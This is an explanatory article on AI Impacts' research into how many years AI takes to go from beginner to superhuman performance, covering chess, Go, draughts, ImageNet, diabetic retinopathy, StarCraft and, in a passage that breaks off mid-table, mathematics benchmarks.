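# AI Impacts on how fast AI crosses the range of human performance

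## The question and AI Impacts' first answer

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how human-level artificial intelligence might arrive and how it would affect the world. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, started it in 2014 with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. Between 2015 and 2020, the group collected historical evidence on how many years machines take to go from matching a weak human at a task to outperforming every human.

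The answer bears on AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would last months or less, and a gradual one would last years or decades. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace explained that people who work on AI risk would plan differently depending on the speed. If a fast "intelligence explosion" (runaway growth in machine ability) is likely, they may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen after it.

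Five terms are needed to follow the cases:

- The human range is the span of performance on a task from a human beginner to the best human.
- Beginner level is the performance of a person who has just learned the task. It marks the bottom of the human range.
- Superhuman level is performance better than that of the best human on record.
- Crossing time is the number of years between the first machine at beginner level and the first at superhuman level.
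- An Elo rating is a score for players of a game, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result between them. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a little over 2800 for a world champion.

### The village idiot and Einstein

The work began as a reply to an argument about brains that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, made in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because people deal socially only with other human minds. His preferred scale starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point a little further along, and continues far beyond them. He argues that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks",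 far smaller than the difference in brain design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed with the diagram when he saw it at the Singularity Summit in 2006, and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

Yudkowsky's essay compares minds but doesn't forecast how long AI would take to get from one to the next. Scott Alexander addressed the timing in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), writing that if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it could for all anyone knows reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day. Grace (2015) had already put the same idea in terms of work in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. Such an AI would never spend years "employable but cognitively limited". It would pass through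 the human range "in a blink", shocking people used to thinking of that range as most of the spectrum.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The brains of the least and the most able humans have nearly the same design, compared with the brains of other animals.
2. Getting from one to the other therefore takes little engineering, compared with the engineering needed to reach the least able human at all.
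3. So AI developers will cover that last stretch very quickly, even if they work no faster than before.

Few people dispute the first step. Grace thinks the second is a mistake, because the cleverest people may have better-working copies of the same design. The third can be partly checked against history, at least for single tasks, because machines have already gone from weak to unbeatable at several of them.

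### The range of human intelligence

AI Impacts' first answer was a web page, *The range of human intelligence*. The page is undated, but Grace (2015) calls it "our new page" in a blog post of 21 January 2015, *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, so it went up in or shortly before that month. Alexander had quoted it at length by August 2017. AI Impacts kept editing the page and last changed the wiki version in September 2023.

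AI Impacts begins by distinguishing two meanings of "distance" between minds. The first is performance, or how well a mind does at tasks people care about. IQ measures part of this and chess Elo a smaller part, but no general measure works across all possible minds, so the group uses the rough spectrum people have in mind when they talk of animal or superhuman intelligence. The second is development effort, or how hard it is to build a machine that reaches a given level. This has no unit either, so the effort needed for one stretch can only be compared with the effort needed for another, such as from a mouse to a human or from a rock to a mouse.

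Yudkowsky's diagram concerns a third quantity, the difference between brain designs. The argument for a fast crossing depends on all three shrinking together, and AI Impacts first set out to show that performance does not shrink with the other two.

For evidence on people, AI Impacts cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. Programmers supposedly differ by a similar factor, though AI Impacts notes that this is disputed. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These gaps are among people who were good enough to enter the field, so the gap across the whole population should be wider.

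People also vary in physical traits and skills. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly identical designs. The tallest people are about four times as tall as the shortest, and differences of about 1.5 times are common. Painters' work ranges from pictures that are hard to tell from a photograph to ones that are arguably hard to tell from a monkey's. AI Impacts treats these differences as weak evidence that thinking ability also varies widely.

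AI Impacts points out that human performance on most tasks goes down to zero, since a person in a coma fails at almost everything. Its impression is that people are spread over the whole range from there to the world champion, but it is more interested in where ordinary people fall.

This evidence shows that near-identical designs can perform very differently, which is enough to refute the inference from similar brains to similar performance. It is much weaker support for the claim that the human range is large "relative to the space below it". The Putnam separates the best young mathematicians from one another, but nearly everyone else would score at or near zero, as would a mouse, so it can't measure the distance between a mouse and a mediocre student. Alexander noticed the same difficulty with chess, which mice can't play at all. AI Impacts itself could not tell how common tenfold gaps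 are, or how much of them comes from general mental ability, training, traits such as persistence, or a mixture of unrelated skills.

### Five examples from AI

The history of machines gives a more direct test, and AI Impacts had five examples from it. Three were board games: chess (roughly forty years from weak to world-champion play), Go (around 25 years for most of the range) and checkers (around forty years). The other two were the American quiz show Jeopardy! and robotic manipulation.

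AI Impacts estimated that AI took "a minimum of a decade" to cross the whole human range at Jeopardy!, although it took only two or three years to go from the level of a lower-ranking champion to beyond the best player in the world. Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat the champion Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts did not know how far a lower-ranking champion is above a beginner, but judged from other games that the distance from beginner to champion must be at least four times the distance Watson's line of progress had covered. At the same pace, covering four times that distance would take eight to twelve years.

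That estimate assumes that skill at Jeopardy! is spread out roughly as it is in other games, and that machines would have moved through the lower levels at the same pace as the upper ones. Because the first assumption comes from the other games, the estimate of a decade is hardly independent evidence that quiz shows behave like those games. People observed only two or three years of progress, near the top of the range.

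AI Impacts said it had done little research on manipulation. Its impression was that robots performed some tasks like a clumsy, slow human, and that no one expected them to reach normal human ability soon. It also cited an estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that robotic grasping and manipulation in general had come less than one percent of the way to human level in twenty years. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a machine that has come less than one percent of the way to human level has barely approached the human range. At best the example shows a slow approach to that range, and it gives no crossing time because no robot had reached the top at the time of writing.

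AI Impacts nevertheless summed up all five skills as taking "on the order of decades". Only the board games support that, and the group conceded that board games might be unusual. It had not looked closely enough at poker, arithmetic or constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) to include them. Grace's January post adds impressions of about two decades for backgammon and gradual movement through the human range for machine translation and automatic driving. It also lists arithmetic, narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as exceptions that went from subhuman to superhuman in years rather than decades.

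### Two conclusions that pull apart

AI Impacts concluded that the range of human performance seems large relative to the range below it. But it also concluded that if we don't know why people differ, "we cannot conclude much at all" from their differences about how fast AI is likely to progress.

AI Impacts argues that human variation is close to useless as evidence about development effort. Harmful mutations would keep human ability widely spread however hard or easy it is to design a better mind, so a wide range doesn't imply a slow crossing. The same reasoning counts against Yudkowsky's side, since the similarity of human brains is no better a guide to the effort needed than unequal test scores are.

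The record of machines does not have that defect, because the time AI takes to cross the human range already includes whatever effort developers needed. It is therefore evidence about pace that doesn't depend on human biology. On the page, AI Impacts uses the five examples mainly to argue that the human range is wide. Grace goes further in the post, arguing that if AI for single tasks generally crosses the human range slowly, then general AI should take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to at least that of an AI researcher. A report on AI timelines from the funder Coefficient Giving cites the post as an example of the case for a slow takeoff, in contrast to Yudkowsky's case for a fast one.

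### The case pages

An argument that rests on crossing times needs better dates than the 2015 page had. AI Impacts supplied them in six pages. Aysja Johnson wrote the earliest, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018), on detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes. The rest followed in October 2020. Grace wrote *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), on the game Americans call checkers. Rick Korzekwa wrote *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), on a real-time strategy video game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), on a test in which a program names what is in a photograph.

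For each task in the 2020 pages, the researcher looks for the best performance so far and the dates when a machine first attempted the task, reached beginner level and reached superhuman level. These dates mark off three periods: from first attempt to beginner, from beginner to superhuman, and beyond. The middle period is the crossing time. The first is a useful comparison, because on Yudkowsky's scale the climb to the weakest human should be long and the rest short.

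The table lists all the reported times, in years. The 2015 figures come from the original page, except the backgammon figure, which is from Grace's post.

| Task | 2015 figure for the human range | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to superhuman | Beyond superhuman | Case page by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 40 | about 0 | about 49 | about 11 (14 by the page's own dates) | Grace |
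| Go | about 25, for most of it | under 19 | over 30 | over 3 | Grace |
| English draughts | about 40 | about 4 (under 10) | about 38 (over 33) | 13, up to perfect play | Grace |
| StarCraft | – | about 0 | about 21, to high professional level only | over 2 | Korzekwa |
| ImageNet | – | over 14 | 3 | over 5 | Korzekwa |
| Diabetic retinopathy | – | – | about 10, from just below expert to slightly above (20 by the page's own dates) | – | Johnson |
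| Jeopardy! | 2 to 3 observed; at least 10 inferred | – | – | – | – |
| Backgammon | about 20 | – | – | – | – |
| Robotic manipulation | not crossed | – | – | – | – |

In chess, Go, draughts and StarCraft, machines spent longer inside the human range than below it, the reverse of what the village idiot argument predicts. ImageNet is the one case that fits the prediction. Machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to pass a trained one.

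But the figures in the middle column cover different ranges of ability. Korzekwa's StarCraft figure stops at a program that beat a strong professional who was not the world's best player. The upper mark for ImageNet is the score of the better of two trained annotators, because there is no serious competition in labelling photographs. Johnson's page does not use the three-part scheme and starts from a program already close to expert level, so its figure leaves out nearly all of the human range.

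AI Impacts' wiki has an overview page for the whole series, *Range of human performance*. In May 2026 the page was still marked as a stub and contained only a list of links, which Grace had last changed in October 2022. The list is missing ImageNet, where AI took three years to cross the human range.

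## Chess, Go and draughts

Machines took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, whichever reasonable dates are used. The early dates are the least certain, because few people kept good records of how well the first programs played. The last column of the table gives the shortest and longest crossing times based on other dates in the evidence.

| Game | Beginner level | Superhuman level | AI Impacts' crossing time | With other possible dates |
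|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | 40 to 56 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | 29 to 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | 32 to 51 years |

### Chess

The starting date comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*, where a chart shows a machine with an Elo rating of about 800 in 1957. AI Impacts could not find Moravec's source, but thinks the machine was probably running the Bernstein program, which the Chess Programming Wiki describes as the first complete chess program. If so, the first program that could play a whole game was already about as good as a human beginner, and machines spent no time below the human range.

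That may only reflect how badly beginners play. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested that the worst human players may be nearly as bad as possible, since some don't seem to look even one move ahead. If so, there is hardly any range of skill below beginner level, and the short time machines spent there is poor evidence against Yudkowsky's picture.

Another chart, in a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, puts a machine above 1000 in about 1950, which would lengthen the crossing time to 56 years. Coles gives no source either. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's date partly because he seemed more reliable, and partly because a later start makes the human range look narrower, so any error would work against its own argument.

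The end date is better documented. Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 in 2006 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list for chess programs. That was higher than Garry Kasparov's 2851, the highest human rating at the time, and Magnus Carlsen's 2882 from 2014, the highest since.

The more famous date is 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won their 1996 match with three wins, two draws and a loss, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. AI Impacts did not use 1997, because winning a match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The margin was one point in six games, and Kasparov scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½ over the two matches.

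Deep Blue has no firm rating either. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post on the history of chess programs, puts it at 2900 on a chart, but the author admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary.

Ending the count with Kasparov's defeat in 1997 would give a crossing time of 40 years. Grace used that end point in 2015, which is why the original figure for chess was about four decades. The 2006 date may be slightly late, since the Swedish list covers programs on ordinary computers, not supercomputers. According to the 2021 post, the same list shows that a program called Shredder 9 had already passed the best humans by 2005.

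#### What the ratings measure

If player A has an Elo rating of R_A and player B has one of R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.91. Rybka's rating is 51 points higher than Kasparov's, so its expected score against him would be 1 / (1 + 10^(−51/400)), or about 0.57.

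The two ratings can be compared only if they come from the same pool of players or from pools linked by games, because adding 500 points to everyone in a pool changes none of the predictions within it. Chess programs now get their ratings mostly by playing one another, while Kasparov got his by playing people, so no one measured the 51-point lead directly. But at the pace programs were improving before 2006, an error of 100 points would move the date by only about two years.

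The average pace is the gain in rating divided by the number of years. The 1984 figure is the first on the Swedish list, for a chess computer called the Novag Super Constellation.

| Period | Best machine rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 1984 | 800 to 1631 | 31 |
| 1984 to 2006 | 1631 to 2902 | 58 |
| 1957 to 2006 (whole human range) | 800 to 2902 | 43 |
| 2006 to 2020 | 2902 to 3558 | 47 |

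The figures before 1984 combine Moravec's unsourced chart with the Swedish list, so the apparent acceleration is uncertain. After 2006, programs kept improving at close to the average pace at which they had crossed the human range. In these averages, at least, progress neither stalled nor suddenly sped up at the level of the best human.

AI Impacts says that later progress lasted about 11 years in its page's summary, but at least 14 in the text. Its dates support 14, because the 3558 rating is from July 2020. The 11 may be left over from an earlier end point, since DeepMind's AlphaZero had reached a rating just below 3500 in 2017.

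#### Starting from a stronger player

The crossing time depends heavily on the starting level. Someone who cares about when machines overtake experts might start from the 10,000th-best player in the world instead of a beginner. If that player is rated about 2400, the best human is about 450 points higher. Machines would close that gap in a little over ten years at 43 points a year, or in about eight years at the faster pace of 1984 to 2006.

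The 10,000th player is probably weaker than that. ChessStats, a site that tracks official ratings, ranks 216,808 players, so the 10,000th is just inside the top 5 percent. The site places a player rated 2278 in the top 2 percent and one rated 2108 in the top 7 percent, so the 10,000th player's rating should be between those two. The climb from there to Kasparov's 2851 would take 13 to 17 years at 43 points a year.

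Either way, AI took most of the 49 years to progress from beginner to strong tournament player. AI can therefore take decades to cross the whole human range but much less time to cross the part that professionals occupy.

#### Hardware and software

Part of the 49 years was spent waiting for better programs. *A closer look at chess scalings* tested Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, by repeatedly halving the computing it could do for each move. With about 17.5 million positions per move it had a rating of 3302, and halving the number of positions lowered the rating by only 14 points. At the low end, going from about 8,500 positions to 4,300 lowered it by 335 points. Results at low settings were noisy, but extra computing clearly helped less when the program was already stronger.

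A steady gain in rating each year therefore required rapidly growing computing power, better programs, or both. The author estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997. Programs written at the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so software was the limiting factor for roughly the last decade of the crossing.

#### The best programs in 2026

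Chess programs have continued to improve. On 27 November 2026, Pohl (2026), who runs a site that tests them, rated a new development version of Stockfish at 3920. It had scored 52.2 percent in 3,000 games against Stockfish 19, whose rating Pohl fixes at 3905. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a 15-point lead. Pohl calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because programs this much stronger than people have no realistic human rating.

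The difference between 3920 and the 2020 figure of 3558 does not measure six years of progress, because the two numbers come from different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports Stockfish 18 at 4093 and 3829 on the lists for two variants of chess with rearranged starting positions.

Computer Chess Index (2026) measured progress on a single scale by testing successive versions of Stockfish under three settings. Between the January 2020 and January 2026 versions, Stockfish gained 225 to 395 points, depending on the setting. That is about 37 to 66 points a year, similar to the pace at which machines crossed the human range.

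### Go

Go players progress from 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have their own dan grades, up to 9. A difference of one amateur grade is worth about one handicap stone, an extra piece the weaker player places on the board before the game.

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. Grace does not know how well it played. For beginner level, she relies on a chart from her 2013 report on progress in algorithms, which suggests that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The chart uses informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote the successful program The Many Faces of Go, and from Sensei's Library, a wiki about the game.

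Fotland warned that the early data are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. 1987 is best read as the latest likely date for beginner-level play. If Zobrist's program already played like a beginner, the crossing took 49 years.

#### From Ke Jie to October 2017

In May 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in a three-game match. As with Deep Blue, one match doesn't prove that the program was better overall, so Grace used a later result. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. Her inference runs as follows:

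1. In Elo terms, winning 89 percent of games means a lead of about 363 points.
2. If the May version was exactly 363 points weaker than Ke Jie, it would beat him in 11 percent of games, and the October version would be his equal.
3. So if the May version would beat Ke Jie in more than 11 percent of games, the October version would beat him in more than half.

The May version of AlphaGo very probably met that condition. It won a three-game match, which a player with an 11 percent chance of winning each game would do only about 3 percent of the time.

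The inference assumes that programs and people can be measured on the same scale of strength. A new version might be especially good at exploiting its predecessor's mistakes, in which case 89 wins would overstate its lead over a human. But the conclusion requires only that the May version was a little better than hopeless against Ke Jie, so 2017 is a much more certain date than 1987. Ending the crossing at AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol would shorten it by a year.

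#### The six-month jump

Alexander had once used Go as an example of a fast crossing. He recalled on Slate Star Codex that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. About six months later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best professionals, by four games to one.

Before 2015 the best Go programs had reached only amateur dan level. According to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an encyclopedia article on the match, Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said that experts in the field thought a victory like AlphaGo's was ten years away.

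Grace's 30 years and Alexander's six months describe different stretches of the same record. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, converts professional grades to amateur ones, which helps show how much of the human range the jump covered. In this conversion, the lowest professional grade equals amateur 6⅓ dan and the highest equals amateur 9 dan, so all the professionals fit within 2⅔ amateur grades.

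From 30 kyu to amateur 9 dan is about 38 grades, so the professionals occupy about 7 percent of the human range. At an even pace over 30 years, machines would have crossed that part in about two years. AlphaGo took six months, so progress did accelerate, but over a small part of the scale. The jump was probably somewhat larger than the professional range, since earlier programs had not quite reached the bottom of that range.

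These percentages are based on counting grades, and gaining a grade may take far more work at the top than at the bottom. The graphs on computer-go.info assume that a one-stone difference means the same at every strength. Grace notes that the top ratings seem closer together.

Alexander also gave a twenty-year version of the story, starting in 1997, when Handtalk, then the best program, beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. The child was probably a strong player, one of three trainee professionals from Taiwan whose games against Handtalk appear in computer-go.info's records. Handtalk won two of the three games. The site treats the trainees as amateur 6-dan players, which puts Handtalk at about 6 kyu after allowing for the handicap. By that reckoning, programs had already climbed 24 of the 38 grades.

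The site's account of why programs improved also helps to explain the uneven pace. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors did little for Go programs, because their search methods could not make good use of them. That changed in 2006 with UCT, a search method that programmers could easily spread across many processors. In late 2014, programmers began to use deep neural networks, which were very effective.

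Spending also rose. Programs at a November 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its first match against a professional, in October 2015. Some of the jump came from a large company investing in a game that had mostly attracted amateurs and small teams.

### Draughts

For draughts, AI Impacts relied on results against human players instead of a rating scale. Most of its dates come from Wikipedia, where it found several discrepancies, and it warns that the data are somewhat unreliable.

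Christopher Strachey, of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, finished the first draughts program in February 1951 and first ran it that July. Arthur Samuel of IBM began another in about 1952 and showed it on American television in February 1956. AI Impacts infers that Samuel's program was at beginner level by then because IBM's share price reportedly rose when the company demonstrated it to shareholders. The page's notes include stronger evidence from the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who says the program could easily defeat novices before it appeared on television.

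The latest plausible date for beginner level is 1962, when Samuel's program beat Robert Nealy, a self-described master. Counting from then gives a crossing time of 32 years. AI Impacts' table lists "over 33" years because it uses 1961 as the latest date, although the game it cites took place in 1962.

That win made the program look much better than it was. Schaeffer and Lake report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996) that Nealy had never reached master level and lost through a trivial mistake. Nealy won a rematch a year later without losing a game. In 1965 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were then playing for the world championship, and lost all eight.

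The press nevertheless reported that computers had mastered draughts, and researchers moved to chess. A team at Duke University built a draughts program in the 1970s that could beat masters, but Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta did not start Chinook until 1989. It became champion five years later.

The crossing time of 38 years includes long periods when hardly anyone was trying, so it overstates how much work the crossing took. A well-funded effort might have finished sooner, but five years of work would not necessarily have been enough in 1962, because Chinook depended on much faster computers and newer search methods.

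#### Was Chinook superhuman in 1994?

Marion Tinsley was the strongest draughts player on record. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses in thousands of games over the last 45 years of Tinsley's life. Two were to Chinook in their 1992 title match, which Tinsley won by four games to two with 33 draws. In their rematch, which began in August 1994, Tinsley withdrew because of ill health after six draws, and Chinook became champion by forfeit. Doctors diagnosed cancer a week later, and he died in April 1995.

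Chinook never won a match against Tinsley over the board. In their matches of 1990, 1992 and 1994, Tinsley won five games and Chinook won two. Six draws in 1994 suggest the two were close, but don't show that Chinook was better. AI Impacts judges that Chinook was nearly a match for the top human that year, yet its table gives 1994 as the year AI reached superhuman level.

A slightly later date, 1996, is easier to defend and would make the crossing time 40 years. Schaeffer and Lake report that Chinook lost only one of its last 242 games against the world's strongest players. In *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007), Chinook's developers judged that by 1996 it was much stronger than every human player. However, they were judging their own program, and Tinsley was no longer alive to test it.

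The 2007 paper settles the matter for later programs by proving that draughts is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The proof first works backwards from the end of the game to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. It then searches forwards from the opening until the lines of play needed for the proof reach a known result.

This "weakly solved" the game, meaning that a program can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position, though it may not find the best move in every position. No human could beat such a program, including Tinsley at his best. If only an unbeatable program counts as superhuman, the crossing took 51 years. Even that program could still get better at beating opponents who make mistakes.

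## Image recognition, eye disease, StarCraft and mathematics

Outside board games, the crossing times range from about two years to twenty or more. These times are harder to compare than those for chess, Go and draughts because researchers often had to find people to test, and the results depend heavily on whom they chose.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted images into 1,000 of these categories. Programs are usually scored by top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the program's five guesses matches the official label.

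Researchers at AI Impacts estimated beginner level by taking the image recognition test and asking a few friends to do the same. The five testers had error rates of 11 to 26 percent, with a median of 19 percent. They had no time limit, so their scores depended partly on patience. The top of the range comes from an earlier study, in which a trained annotator got 5.1 percent of 1,500 images wrong.

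The neural network AlexNet passed beginner level in image recognition in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 percent. Another network, ResNet, passed the trained annotator in 2015, with an error rate of 4.49 percent, so the crossing took three years.

Starting from a different tester would not lengthen the crossing much. The best program in the 2010 contest had an error rate of 28.2 percent, worse than the weakest tester's, so the crossing began in 2011 at the earliest. Starting from the strongest tester would shorten the crossing, because AlexNet was not yet that good and the crossing would begin later.

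The end date is much less certain. ResNet beat the annotator by 0.6 percentage points, but the annotator's score was based on 1,500 images and has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. One annotator's score is also a poor estimate of the best human performance.

#### A better test of people

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs et al., 2020) compared models with five trained people, all co-authors. While labelling, each person could consult 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 for the earlier annotators. They also had a guide to easily confused categories, written during their training.

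They dropped top-5 error because it makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can guess all five and is sure to include the correct one. Their own measure, multi-label accuracy, allows one guess and accepts any label that fits the picture.

The five people scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent. They were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when researchers first claimed superhuman accuracy. Only the newest models, from 2020, came close to the best person, and the best of them scored 95.5 percent. The paper describes the best model and the best person as on par, although the result of its statistical test was still in the person's favour.

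Measured from AlexNet in 2012 to the models of 2020, the crossing time is about eight years instead of three. This figure is rough because its start and end are based on different measures, and no untrained person took the new test. It may also be too short, because on a second set of photographs, collected in nearly the same way as the first, the best model's score fell to 89.6 percent while the same person scored 96.5 percent.

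AI Impacts' figure of over 14 years below the human range also depends on the starting date chosen. It starts in 1998 with LeNet, an early image-recognition network that appeared 11 years before ImageNet. Programs in the ImageNet contest reached beginner level after two years, but that count leaves out the many years of earlier work that the first entrants could draw on.

### Diabetic retinopathy

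Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the back of the eye, and two numbers describe how well a person or program does so:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears.

Both measures are needed, because a program that flagged everyone would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. Johnson collected the following results, scoring individual doctors against the pooled judgement of several experts.

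| Who or what graded the images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First known program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Program from 2016 | 94% | 72% |
| Google's system, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |

The 1996 program detected more cases of the disease than the average ophthalmologist, but it raised false alarms for 16.5 percent of healthy people, compared with 5 percent for the doctors. Google's system missed 2.5 percent of cases and raised false alarms for 6.6 percent of healthy people.

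Johnson calls this slightly superhuman. At that setting, though, the system's specificity was a little below the doctors' average, so it did not beat them on both measures. Google found the system to be on par with eight ophthalmologists.

Johnson's "around ten years" should be twenty, because the dates are 1996 and 2016. The results in between do not show steady progress. Different teams used different sets of photographs, and some looked for any sign of the disease while others looked only for cases serious enough to refer to a specialist.

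Johnson's page has no score for an untrained person. If the 1996 program was the first, machines entered the human range near expert level and then took two decades to surpass experts.

A more recent London study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), ran eight commercial systems on images from about 200,000 screening visits between 2021 and 2022. It compared their results with the final grades from a service in which up to three people examine each patient's images.

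For moderate-to-severe disease and worse, the systems did as well as or better than the primary graders, who look at the images first. Results were more mixed across all cases that needed referral. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7 to 98.7 percent, and the systems flagged 13.5 to 69.5 percent of patients who did not need referral.

England's screening programme expects human graders to have a sensitivity above 85 percent and a specificity above 80 percent. Only one of the eight systems, Remidio, met both standards. This comparison is harsh because the systems' intended use in the study was to filter out low-risk patients before people checked the rest, and false alarms matter less than missed cases for that use. Still, years after Google's result, most commercial systems were not better than trained graders at the whole task.

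### StarCraft

Korzekwa says AI took about 21 years to cross the range of human performance in StarCraft, from 1998 to 2018, although those dates are 20 years apart. Both dates are uncertain.

StarCraft came with a computer opponent in 1998, but that program had information hidden from human players. Korzekwa's starting date depends on private conversations with people who write programs for StarCraft tournaments. He gathered from them that a program without such an advantage could have beaten a new player from the beginning, but he reports no match that shows this.

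The end date is 19 December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. MaNa had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The match was in StarCraft II, but the 1998 start date is for the original game and its expansion, Brood War, so the crossing time spans two different games.

#### The dispute over speed

StarCraft players control many units at once in real time, so a player who gives commands faster has an advantage. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed and said it was similar to a human's, but many observers disagreed. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined recordings of the games to see who was right.

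Speed in StarCraft is usually measured in actions per minute. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa was also faster in their fastest five seconds, with a rate of 615 to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached that speed early in the game by switching repeatedly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its top speed in battle, when every command mattered, and made no misplaced clicks.

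Korzekwa then compared speeds only during battles. In 15 games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar's peak was near or above 500 in every game it won against MaNa. He concluded that its speed substantially influenced the match.

AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once, while a human has to move a camera around it. In January 2019 MaNa played a version with a similar camera restriction and won. That version had trained for half as long, so its loss does not show how much the wider view helped.

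In a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader of Korzekwa's post argued that AlphaStar won by making decisions faster, which is part of playing well, rather than by clicking faster. People can click fast enough to control units individually, the reader said, but in a real game they need time to work out what to do. Whether the match counts as a fair win therefore depends on whether the task is to play StarCraft by any means or to play it at human speed.

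By either standard, AlphaStar had not reached superhuman level by 2019, 21 years after StarCraft's release. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it ranked in the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players on the game's European servers that year, but was still not as good as the very best.

### Mathematics

AI Impacts has no case page on mathematics. The new estimate below applies the group's method to published test scores, but it is not one of the group's results.

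*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions. Each problem has a single final answer, so a computer can mark it. For a rough human comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand.

A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got 8 out of 20 right, or 40 percent. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship of school mathematics, got 18, or 90 percent. The other four people got 13, 14, 15 and 18.

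The best language model at the time scored 6.9 percent. The paper estimated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40 percent. It described that as impractical and predicted that progress would require better methods.

Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Minerva, a model with about 500 billion parameters, had passed 40 percent. The researchers had trained an existing Google model further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also had it attempt each problem 64 times and scored its most common answer.

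The table shows how much repeated attempts affect scores. The GPT-4 figures come from *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its own models, and the o1 figures come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Google's scores for a mathematical version of Gemini 1.5 Pro come from Wccftech's *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You* (2024).

| Model | Score reported | One attempt | Answer chosen from many attempts |
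|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | March 2021 | 6.9% | – |
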